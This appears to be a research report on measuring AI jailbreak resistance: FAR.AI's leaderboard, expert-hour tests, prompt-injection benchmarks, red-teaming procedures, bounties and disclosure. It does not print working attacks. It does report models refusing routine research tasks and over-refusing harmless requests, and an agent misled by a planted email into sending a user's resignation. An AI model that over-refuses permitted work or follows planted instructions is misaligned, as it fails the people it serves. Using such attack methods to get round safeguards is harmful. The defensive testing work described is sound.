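The outcome of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill, and two models may face quite different attacks, which makes the models harder to compare. An adaptive test also has to query the target repeatedly as it searches for an attack that works. A static test, in which the attacks do not change in response to the target, needs fewer queries and can use the same attacks on every model.

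### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The largest recent comparison of this static kind comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, which launched its leaderboard in July 2026 together with a minimum standard for safeguards. Timm and colleagues collected 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are openly harmful, and the rest are technical requests that state no intention but ask for information with little legitimate use. Outside specialists reviewed the technical half and agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where harmful procedures can resemble industrial ones.

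The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. All 1,500 attacks are static.

Three automated graders scored each answer for how far it complied with the request, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack had to satisfy all three to succeed. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one domain.

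Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the attacks were tested in stages. Each attack was first tried on eight requests per domain and went on only if it succeeded on at least four. It then had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests before it was tried on the full set. The first stage eliminates few effective attacks, because an attack that works 75% of the time will pass it about 97% of the time.

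| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The expert had half as many attacks as the random method, so the totals understate the advantage of expertise. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model. The two methods did well and badly in much the same places (correlation 0.93), which suggests that the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

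Biology was an exception to Grok's poor results. Timm and colleagues found no universal biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5 by either method, although the expert's attacks had produced ten on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains the newer model did no better, or did worse, so whatever SpaceXAI changed for biology evidently did not carry over to them.

Grading errors make the biology result less certain than it looks. A human check of 600 answers found that the automated graders had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. In biology they missed a third. If those misses were spread evenly, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the threshold. The misses cannot have been spread quite so evenly, because ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 met the threshold, but the graders may well have missed some universal biology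 jailbreaks.

Missed successes are less of a concern for the two models with no recorded successes. After a second review, people found no real jailbreak in 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, earlier models from the same developers. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 in the main test.

By the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 random attacks are still compatible with a success rate as high as 0.3%. Out of 100 million possible combinations, that would leave up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks, though many would be near-copies of one another. The 500 expert attacks are harder to interpret statistically because one person chose them, and another expert might have chosen differently. Neither set measures resistance to adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left for a later edition because of their cost.

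OpenAI's own results make GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker. *Path to Astra*, a post the company published in September 2026, reports that Sol refused 59% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, while the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. This does not contradict FAR.AI's result, because OpenAI was describing improvements in the model's own refusals, whereas FAR.AI attacked the complete service, in which classifiers can stop what the model does not refuse. The attacks were also different, and a jailbreak that works on half of all requests would lower Sol's refusal rate without counting as universal.

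### How FAR.AI computed the cost

The $58 and $278 are averages that Timm and colleagues calculated by dividing what they spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. These figures imply total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a real attacker may need only one jailbreak, and has to make sure that it is reliable. The paper therefore also multiplies several quantities to estimate the cost to an attacker who tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first that proves universal.

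1. The price of one attempt, from the length of the prompt and answer and the developer's published rates.
2. The number of attempts per candidate. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Those that remain go through a longer test of 103 requests, a number large enough to distinguish with reasonable confidence between a jailbreak that works 75% of the time and one that works 85% of the time.
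3. The number of candidates the attacker goes through before one passes. The more of them that work, the sooner this happens.
4. A correction for duplicates. Ten successful jailbreaks that share most of their building blocks amount to little more than one discovery, so the estimate goes up when the successes resemble one another.

On this basis, a universal jailbreak costs an estimated $102 (chemistry) to $206 (cyber) on Grok 4.5, and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both ranges exclude biology, where the researchers had no success to base an estimate on.

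The estimated cost of breaking a safeguard depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. For Grok's cyber domain, FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the simple average of $24. The second estimate is $206, and an attacker who skipped the short test and ran every candidate on 103 requests would pay $954. The ranking of the models is much more trustworthy than any one price. When Timm and colleagues varied the other assumptions, the dollar amounts changed, but Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and the other two cost much more.

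The "over $14,200" figure needs the most care. If no jailbreak succeeds, the average cost per success can't be calculated, because that would mean dividing by zero. Timm and colleagues therefore calculate the cost using the highest success rate that their failures do not rule out at 95% confidence, which by the rule of three is about three successes in the whole set. They conclude that an attacker would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. But the figure is an average, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If every candidate has the same chance of working, about 39% of attackers would succeed for half the average cost or less.

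The paper gives the same $14,200 wherever FAR.AI's search found nothing, including for biology on Grok 4.5. The figure is also the same with and without the short test, although that test cut the cost of breaking Grok and Gemini by a factor of about five to eleven. It therefore seems to reflect the size of the search more than how hard Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is to break. FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold gap compares this figure with the simple average of $58. Using the second estimate for Grok as well gives a gap of about 70 to 140 times, depending on the domain, which is still very large.

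These amounts cover only what the attacker pays to use the model. They exclude wages and the cost of building the attack software, so they apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Spending $58 also doesn't buy harmful information in every domain, although the summary describes it as enough for an attack that extracted such information "across every domain we tested". The paper counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in at least one of the five domains, and reports none for biology on Grok 4.5.

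### Hours of expert work

Britain's AI Security Institute measures effort in the working time of its own specialists, who adapt as they go. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. It also says the institute's testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. Davies described a comparison of this size, in which the earlier model took ten minutes and the later one seven hours. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time is for finding a universal jailbreak. It defines this as a general way round a model's safety rules, which is a less exact standard than FAR.AI's 75%.

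The most recent figure dates from May 2026, when The Star reported that the team had broken the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking advice in about six hours. Comparing this with the earlier seven hours cannot show whether OpenAI's safeguards had become weaker, because the earlier figure may be for a subject other than hacking. According to Davies's evidence, the subject alone can change the time thirtyfold.

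The six-hour result is also consistent with FAR.AI's test, which found no universal jailbreaks on OpenAI's models. An expert who can study each refusal and adapt may succeed within a day even when 1,500 prepared attacks fail. So a developer should not treat a score of zero on the leaderboard as evidence that its model would withstand the institute's team.

An outsider would probably need longer than the institute does. In an account of their work together on biological safeguards, OpenAI says it gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some defences so that the team could test others separately. The company may have given different access for other tests. Inside access makes the testing more thorough, but "six hours" is then the time needed by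 a practised team with the company's help.

Expert hours are also hard to compare over time, because a team that has broken many models brings better methods to the next one. A model that takes as long to break as its predecessor may therefore be better defended. Automation also reduces the hours needed. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems, replacing some of the expert's labour with computing. A report of hours should therefore also state how many queries the team sent and what they cost.

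Davies attributes the improvement in jailbreak resistance to investment in safeguards. Across the models he compared, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so a developer cannot expect its next model to be harder to jailbreak merely because it is more capable.

### Prompt injection in Gray Swan's tracker

Tests of prompt injection need their own budget and definition of success. The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) includes a prompt-injection test among the 17 benchmarks in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December.

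According to iAfrica, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the best result. Gemini 4 Carbon followed at 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the 15 attacks were independent and equally effective, these rates would mean about a 0.15% chance of success per attack for Argon and 17% for Nemotron. Someone who plants instructions on thousands of web pages has many more than 15 chances, so even Argon's rate gives companies good reason to limit what a deployed assistant can do.

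Google's good result here is consistent with Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor results on FAR.AI's leaderboard, because both the model and the type of attack are different. A company choosing a model for an email assistant would learn more from Gray Swan's test, while one worried about customers seeking help with explosives would learn more from FAR.AI's. The tracker also covers chemical and biological misuse, and iAfrica reports that safeguards in those areas weaken under sustained pressure.

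Gray Swan sells testing and protection to AI developers, and it worked with Nvidia on 12 of the benchmarks. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control. Nvidia's own model ranked last, which is at least consistent with that claim.

### When an attack pays

A price or a number of hours is more useful when a developer compares it with what the attacker stands to gain. In a simple model, a criminal spends c to find a jailbreak, gains v from it each day, and can use it for d days until the developer fixes it. The attack is profitable if v × d is greater than c.

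If the jailbreak costs $3,000 to find and brings in $500 a day, it has to last more than six days to make a profit. The criminal makes $2,000 if the fix takes ten days and loses $1,500 if it takes three, even though the jailbreak was equally easy to find in both cases. Halving the time it takes to fix the jailbreak deters the criminal as much as doubling the cost of the search would, which gives a developer a second way to reach Vassilev's goal of making exploits uneconomic.

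The count of days starts when the jailbreak is first used, so it includes the time the developer takes to notice it. The fix also has to cover close variations. If the criminal can alter the blocked jailbreak for $300 and use the new version for one day, each new version still brings a profit of $200.

The model also assumes that the attacker must use this developer's product. FAR.AI's results suggest that an attacker turned away by Claude Fable 5 could try Grok 4.5 at a tiny fraction of the cost. The relevant c is then the lowest cost among models that are good enough for the purpose. Better safeguards at one company still protect its own service, but they may do little to reduce total crime.

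Some attackers, such as those who want to build a weapon, may be willing to lose any amount of money. Fixing a jailbreak quickly can still help if their project needs many answers, as Anthropic assumes, because a fix after a few days would interrupt it. If one answer is enough to do the damage, even a fast fix comes too late.

### Harmless prompts as a check

A safeguard that blocked everything would defeat every attack, so testers also need to measure over-refusal. A good way is to pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, a request for instructions on laundering money through a small business could be paired with a question about how auditors recognise such laundering. A safeguard that blocks both is probably reacting to the subject. If it blocks only the first, it has made the distinction its designers wanted.

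*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), produced for the company Scale, applied this method to national security and public safety. Experts wrote 1,010 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart and comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about the answer, which let an automated grader check for specific dangerous content instead of judging the answer as a whole.

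The models in that study are now old, but their scores show why one number is not enough. On scales of 0 to 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of about 14 and an over-refusal score of 21.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much worse risk score, 66, but an over-refusal score of only 1.4. A buyer who saw only the risk scores would have picked Claude without knowing how many harmless requests it refused. OpenAI's o1 had a moderately higher risk score than Claude, about 22, but a much lower over-refusal score, 5.2. Developers can evidently improve one score without worsening the other by the same amount.

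OpenAI claims, based on its own evaluation, that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. The improvement could affect specialists and ordinary users differently.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* presents a 2026 test with 61 routine research tasks, adapted from published studies, and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, refusals ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks about as often as hazardous ones, or more often, so their refusals inconvenienced researchers and gave little protection. A stricter test, however, would match each hazardous task with a harmless version, as *FORTRESS* does.

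Testers should measure how often jailbreaks succeed and how often harmless prompts are blocked on the same version of the system, at the same settings. A classifier blocks whatever scores above a threshold that the developer chooses. If the developer lowered the threshold for the jailbreak test and raised it for the test of harmless prompts, both results would look excellent, but no user could get both from one product.

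## How to run red-teaming continuously

Even a careful measurement describes only one version of a system, and versions change quickly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier. The classifier blocked a jailbreak that outsiders had reported, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Jailbreak and over-refusal figures from early June were out of date within a month. Continuous red-teaming means repeating the search for jailbreaks when something changes, and keeping every confirmed finding so testers can try it on later versions.

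A company can red-team badly and still claim credit for it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that it was often unclear what "red-teaming" covered, and warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They proposed a bank of questions to guide each exercise. A written procedure serves the same purpose by letting an outsider check what the testers tried, on which version of the model, and what the company did about the results.

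Much of the public knowledge about large-scale red-teaming comes from Microsoft, whose AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from that work, the last of which is that nobody will ever finish securing AI systems.

### One round, from scope to retest

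1. Set the scope. The team writes down the harm it will try to cause, the system it will attack and the kind of person it will imitate. Bullwinkel and colleagues start with the harm and work backwards to possible routes, which makes useful findings more likely than starting with a favourite attack. The person need not be hostile. Microsoft's testers have also played users in distress, and the researchers think a harmful answer is probably worse when an innocent user receives it by accident.

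2. Get written permission. The owner of the product has to agree, and so does the developer if another company runs the model. Otherwise the developer may mistake the tests for an attack and close the account. The permission should name the accounts, the dates, the data that testers may touch and what they must do with dangerous answers.

3. Choose the testers. A team needs people who know how models fail and people who know the harmful subject. Microsoft's red team has had to call in specialists to judge answers that neither it nor a language model could assess. Testers also read a great deal of disturbing material, so they need a way to step back from the work and support for their mental health.

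4. Search. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple methods first and attacking the whole product, since real attackers do both. In one video-processing application, Microsoft's testers found an outdated software component that could have exposed internal resources. A test of the model alone would have missed it. Testers should log failed attempts too, because a count of findings means little without the effort behind it.

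5. Confirm. A second tester repeats the finding from the written record alone. Models vary their answers, so this can take patience. If a jailbreak works one time in five, three independent tries will all fail about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%), and a tester who then gives up will discard a real weakness. Fourteen tries give a better than 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

6. Record. Microsoft's format covers the system, the person imitated, the method, the weakness and the impact. A useful record also states the model version, the settings, the number of tries and who must deal with the finding. It contains a working jailbreak, so few people should have access to it.

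7. Store the finding as a regression test. The test consists of the original attempt, several variations, a rule for judging the answer and a harmless request on the same subject.

8. Retest after the fix, using the new test, all the older ones and the harmless requests. A fix can introduce new risks, which is why Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair.

The second tester should also look for the cause. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a report from Anthropic's first bounty on its classifiers that looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a fault in the surrounding software. The output classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the system still delivered up to 128 more tokens. This needed a software fix, and retraining the classifier would not have helped.

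Stored findings let a developer compare versions with little effort. Before its May 2025 release, Anthropic reran bounty attacks that had obtained at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. An earlier system blocked 93.1% of them and the release candidate blocked 98.3%, so the share that got through fell by about three-quarters. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI jailbreaks, tests each new model against every jailbreak in its catalogue that has ever worked. It reported that it already had eleven jailbreaks of Fable 5 when one by Amazon researchers made the news. 0DIN has a commercial interest in such counts, and eleven minor jailbreaks could matter less than a single serious one. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of the model.

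A regression set can't reveal a new kind of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks have the same limit, because they measure harms that are already defined. When models became more persuasive, for example, Microsoft's team investigated whether a model could run a scam from start to finish. A programme therefore needs separate time for new searches, or the growing set of old tests will gradually take up all the time available.

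### What should trigger a new round

Six kinds of event make earlier results unreliable:

- A new model. More capable models can understand inputs that smaller ones cannot, so attacks that used to fail may start to work. Microsoft also found that its larger Phi-3 models followed instructions better, which may make them easier to jailbreak.
- Further training. Training a model for one purpose can change its refusals in unrelated subjects.
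- A changed system prompt, which contains the deploying company's standing instructions. A sentence that tells the model to be more accommodating may also weaken its refusals.
- A new tool or data source. This increases the harm that an existing jailbreak can do, and it may give outsiders a new place to plant instructions.
- A report from outside. Testers have to confirm it and look for variations.
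- Elapsed time. Attackers keep learning while the system stays the same.

Anthropic's rules cover several of these. A designated officer reviews the safeguards before the company releases a substantially different model, puts an existing model into a new product or offers a new form of access, such as letting customers train it further. If the company learns of a change that could seriously weaken its case for the safeguards, the officer has 30 days to investigate and act. The company also reassesses the whole case at least once a year. The review of new products is easy to neglect, as Anthropic learned when it found that its classifiers had been off for eleven months on its contractor platforms.

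The amount of testing can be proportionate to the change. A reworded system prompt may need only the regression set, which can run automatically overnight. Adding a tool that sends money warrants several days of searching for new attacks, because no stored test covers that ability.

Anthropic completed a full round in less than three weeks after the report from Amazon's researchers. It confirmed the finding, compared it with what other models could do, trained the new classifier and measured the result. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

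Companies that rent a model may need a new round of red-teaming even if they haven't changed anything themselves. Customers lost all access to Fable 5 on 12 June, and those who switched to another model needed to test their products again. Since Fable 5 returned, requests that the classifier blocks go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a company whose product uses this fallback has to test both models.

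### Four sources of findings

| Source | Catches best | Main costs | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house experts | Weaknesses that depend on knowing the design; faults before release | Salaries; time taken from other work | Ideas outside the team's habits |
| Outside institutes | Misuse that takes rare expertise to recognise; overstated company claims | Staff to support the testers; time before a release | Everyday faults in particular products |
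| Paid bounties | Unexpected approaches from many people | Prizes, model use and review of reports | Jailbreaks the rules do not reward; experts who do not take part |
| Automated attackers | Large numbers of variations; long sequences of actions | Computing, engineering and checking | Harms that the automated judge cannot recognise |

In-house work can delay other projects, and budgets do not always show this. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams, whose own projects presumably had to wait.

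Outside institutes are valuable mainly because they reach their conclusions independently of the developer. This benefit shrinks when the public hears those conclusions only from the developer. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but gave no figures from their tests. By contrast, the British AI Security Institute has published its own comparisons of how long it took to break different models. Anthropic has promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, and help from its technical staff.

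There is good evidence that no single source is enough. In their paper on Anthropic's newer classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues report that bounty testers sent 569,000 queries to a two-stage system. The testers found five serious weaknesses, each of which produced answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. None produced answers to all eight in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. Experts outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks of the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort. With the bounty alone, Anthropic would have overestimated the system's strength.

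### What Anthropic's bounties found

Anthropic's first classifier bounty, whose results it published in early 2025, drew 800 applications. The company invited 405 people, and about 183 actively participated over two months. It offered up to $15,000 for a method that obtained answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automated grader found that it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. For most of the programme, testers could revise each report once after feedback.

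They submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest, so a different choice of questions could have made the same classifiers look much stronger or weaker.

Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs and testers' accounts that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid them $95,000, or roughly $20 an hour, which is very low for skilled work. The $95,000 excludes the cost of running the models and reviewing the reports.

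The prototype that resisted all this effort also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict to sell. The bounty showed that an extremely cautious classifier is hard to break, but it didn't test how well a usable one would hold up.

In February 2025 Anthropic ran its week-long public challenge on different classifiers. Participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours, by Anthropic's estimate. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour spent by all participants.

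Participants had an important advantage over real attackers, because an automated grader kept telling them whether their answers were detailed enough. On the sixth question, the successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in a live service. On the other hand, the classifiers were larger than those it later deployed, and it allowed them more over-refusals. The result is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the deployed product.

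Anthropic tested something closer to that product in May 2025, when it offered invited testers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet released (Anthropic, 2025). When the programme closed, the testers moved on to the classifiers protecting the newly released Claude Opus 4, so their experience carried over. The safeguards report of that month doesn't give the number of jailbreaks from this bounty, but it describes several methods, found by bounty testers and others, that extracted relevant information. Most produced much worse answers than an unprotected model gives, and Anthropic had a fix for each.

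A bounty has to pay enough to attract people who could use or sell a jailbreak elsewhere. Anthropic calculated that its top payment of $26,000 would be worth $520 an hour to a skilled tester who needed 50 hours. For a tester who expects to succeed only one time in ten, the average falls to $52 an hour. The company therefore monitors how many testers remain active and whether jailbreaks sell for more on black markets, and may raise its payments in response.

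By March 2026 the bounty had become permanent. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak on a set of biological questions. This is less than the $45,000 maximum in February's Risk Report, perhaps because Anthropic sometimes runs separate programmes on unreleased classifiers. Accepted testers can use the latest model with its live classifiers for free, but only for authorised red-teaming. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has already fixed. The agreement keeps effective methods from spreading, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how serious the findings were.

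The programme that Anthropic launched on HackerOne for Fable 5 in mid-2026 covers cyberattacks instead. Its scope is harder to define because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic therefore published a list of what the classifiers should block, including ransomware and exploit development. Anthropic excluded fraud without malware and methods that only make Claude reveal its system prompt, which the company publishes anyway.

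Some work falls between these, such as finding software flaws that other available models can also find. The classifiers block much of it as a precaution, so a tester who gets past them may still have found something that Anthropic regards as minor. Anthropic placed Amazon's report in this category. Without a published list, testers might spend weeks on such findings and then dispute the payment.

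### OpenAI's automated attacker

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, includes an agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. Attackers can plant instructions in any email or web page the agent might read, and there are far too many of these for human testers to examine. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to search for such attacks.

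The attacking model proposes an instruction, and a simulator returns a full record of how the browser agent would reason and act in response. The attacking model uses this record to revise the instruction, several times if necessary, before it produces a final version. OpenAI trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to success. This method suits long tasks in which success becomes clear only at the end. The attacking model has an advantage over criminals because it can see the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders.

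The attacker found ways to make the agent carry out harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in external reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email misled it into sending the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that still worked and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also uses the attacks it finds to improve monitoring and other safeguards. It did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the browser became.

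Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and that Brave, which makes its own browser, warned that all AI browsers are vulnerable. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, told users that the company was investing heavily in automated red-teaming and rapid response to stay ahead of attackers.

Automation works especially well here because a program can easily check whether the agent sent the resignation letter. Judging whether an answer about chemistry would help someone make a weapon is much harder for a program. However, a simulator restricts the search to what it reproduces, so attacks that depend on a feature of a real website may go unnoticed.

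Microsoft uses automation more as a tool for human testers. Its red team developed and published PyRIT, a tool that generates attack attempts, runs them and scores the answers. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, PyRIT lets the team cover far more than manual testing could and estimate how often a failure occurs. People still choose which risks to investigate, design attacks on whole systems and judge what an answer would mean to a distressed user or in another culture.

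### Warning signs

A red-teaming programme can keep running tests after it has stopped finding anything new. One sign is that testers mostly repeat known attacks, which are quicker to run and make it easy to report many tests. The log should therefore record what share of testing time goes to new ideas. If that share falls, the company can bring in someone who does not know the product or has a different speciality. OpenAI's automated attacker found strategies that its human testers had missed, which suggests that even a well-funded team develops habits.

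Automated judges can also count harmless text as a successful jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues concluded that bounty testers had mostly exploited the grader and seldom defeated the classifiers. Long, general answers could score enough points to pass even when they were much less useful than an unprotected model's. An automated attacker would probably learn to exploit its judge in the same way, since its training rewards whatever the judge accepts.

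Judges make the opposite mistake too. In the public challenge, the grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of submissions for one question. Anthropic found, however, that rerunning the grader would have changed only 0.26% of outcomes. Bullwinkel and colleagues trust automated judges with simple tasks such as recognising hate speech, but not with medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. A specialist should therefore regularly read samples of both the answers the judge passed and those it failed.

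Tests can leak into training data and make a safeguard look better than it is. Anthropic's bounty rules allow it to use submissions to develop its models. The findings help it improve its safeguards, but an attack used in training is no longer a fair test. For one evaluation, Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with methods they had kept out of the training data. A deploying company has less control because every stored test passes through the developer's service, so the company should check whether its contract allows the developer to train on those tests. Writing new variations each quarter can also expose a leak. A system that blocks 98% of the stored tests but only 70% of the new ones has probably learned the stored tests.

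Findings without an owner tend to stay open. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. This lets testers concentrate on testing, but it works only if each finding is assigned to a specific person with a deadline. If a company rents its model, the model's developer may be the only one who can correct the weakness, but someone at the company must still report it, follow up and decide whether to restrict the product in the meantime. The age of the oldest serious finding is often a better measure of a programme than the number of findings closed.

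A falling count of findings may only mean that people are searching less. Suppose a team reports twelve findings from 600 hours of red-teaming in one quarter and five from 150 hours in the next. The count has fallen by more than half, but the rate has risen from 2 to 3.3 findings per 100 hours.

Anthropic's figures show the same effect in reverse. Testers found two serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier and five in the two-stage system that followed, but they sent the second system two and a half times as many queries, so the rate was almost identical, at about nine per million. The rate per query can also mislead, because testers took less time on average to find a serious weakness in the two-stage system, at 33 hours. A team should therefore report both queries and hours, especially if it has started using automated tools, which can multiply queries without adding new ideas.

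### An illustrative quarter for a company that rents its model

This example uses a fictional home insurer with 500 employees. Its customer assistant runs on another company's model, reads documents that customers upload, looks up their policies and can approve payments of up to $200. The insurer cannot retrain the model or its classifiers, but it can change the system prompt, the tools, the data the assistant can reach and any screening it runs itself. The schedule and all its figures are illustrative.

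| Week | Work | Days of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Update the list of tools, data and worst outcomes; renew the developer's permission to test | 2 |
| 2–3 | A security engineer and a claims specialist look for new ways to obtain an improper payment or another customer's data | 8 |
| 4 | A colleague confirms the findings; each gets an owner and a deadline | 2 |
| 5–6 | Owners make fixes or report the weakness to the developer; testers store regression tests and retest | 5 |
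| 7–8 | An outside tester attacks the product before seeing any earlier findings | 5 |
| 9–10 | Staff confirm, fix, store and retest the new findings | 5 |
| 11 | The claims specialist reads 100 automated verdicts, half of them successes | 1 |
| 12 | The head of the product receives the findings per 100 hours, the over-refusal rate and the age of each open finding | 1 |
| 13 | Reserve for rounds that a change or an outside report triggers | 5 |

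This comes to 34 days, or about half of one full-time job. The insurer concentrates the search on payments and customer data because its own worst outcomes would involve them. It leaves weapons questions mainly to the developer, which has the specialists and controls the classifiers.

The regression set runs automatically every Monday and after each change to the system prompt, the tools or the model version. Each session runs 120 stored tests ten times each and 300 harmless requests once, for a total of 1,500 requests, which costs $30 at two cents a request. If a jailbreak returned and worked one time in five, a session would have about an 89% chance of detecting it, and the chance that two sessions in a row would both miss it is only about 1%.

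The five reserve days are probably the most useful to keep, although they are the easiest to cut. The developer can change the model at any time, and if it does so in week 5, the insurer should run the regression set that day and have the outside tester switch to the new version. Further testing of the old model would only find weaknesses in a product that customers no longer use.

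## How to report and rate a jailbreak

Suppose the insurer's outside tester finds a jailbreak of the underlying model. Only the developer can fix it, so the insurer reports it to them. The developer must then check the report, judge how serious the jailbreak is and set a deadline for a fix. It must also warn other developers whose models have the same weakness and decide what to tell the public.

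Since 1988 CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has accepted reports of software flaws, arranged fixes with the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. Researchers typically kept a flaw secret for a few months while the companies fixed it, and could then publish. In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute explored how to adapt this practice to AI safeguards. The practice fits jailbreaks imperfectly because a jailbreak may work on one try and fail on the next, affect several companies' models at once, or exploit a weakness that no developer can fully correct.

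### Receiving and reproducing a report

Many researchers have nowhere to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that among the leading developers only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite way to do so. To report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to either company, a researcher must be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google refers people to the feedback buttons in its products, which let a user mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method used to get it.

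In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. His screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Both authors have a professional interest in better channels, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But leaving such a report unanswered would be a serious failure whoever sent it.

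Researchers also take a legal risk, because looking for harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, a standard form for reporting flaws, and a system for passing reports to everyone affected. Developers may also have a legal reason to avoid reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a risk could later help someone sue for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this explains some of the silence, but they have no direct evidence.

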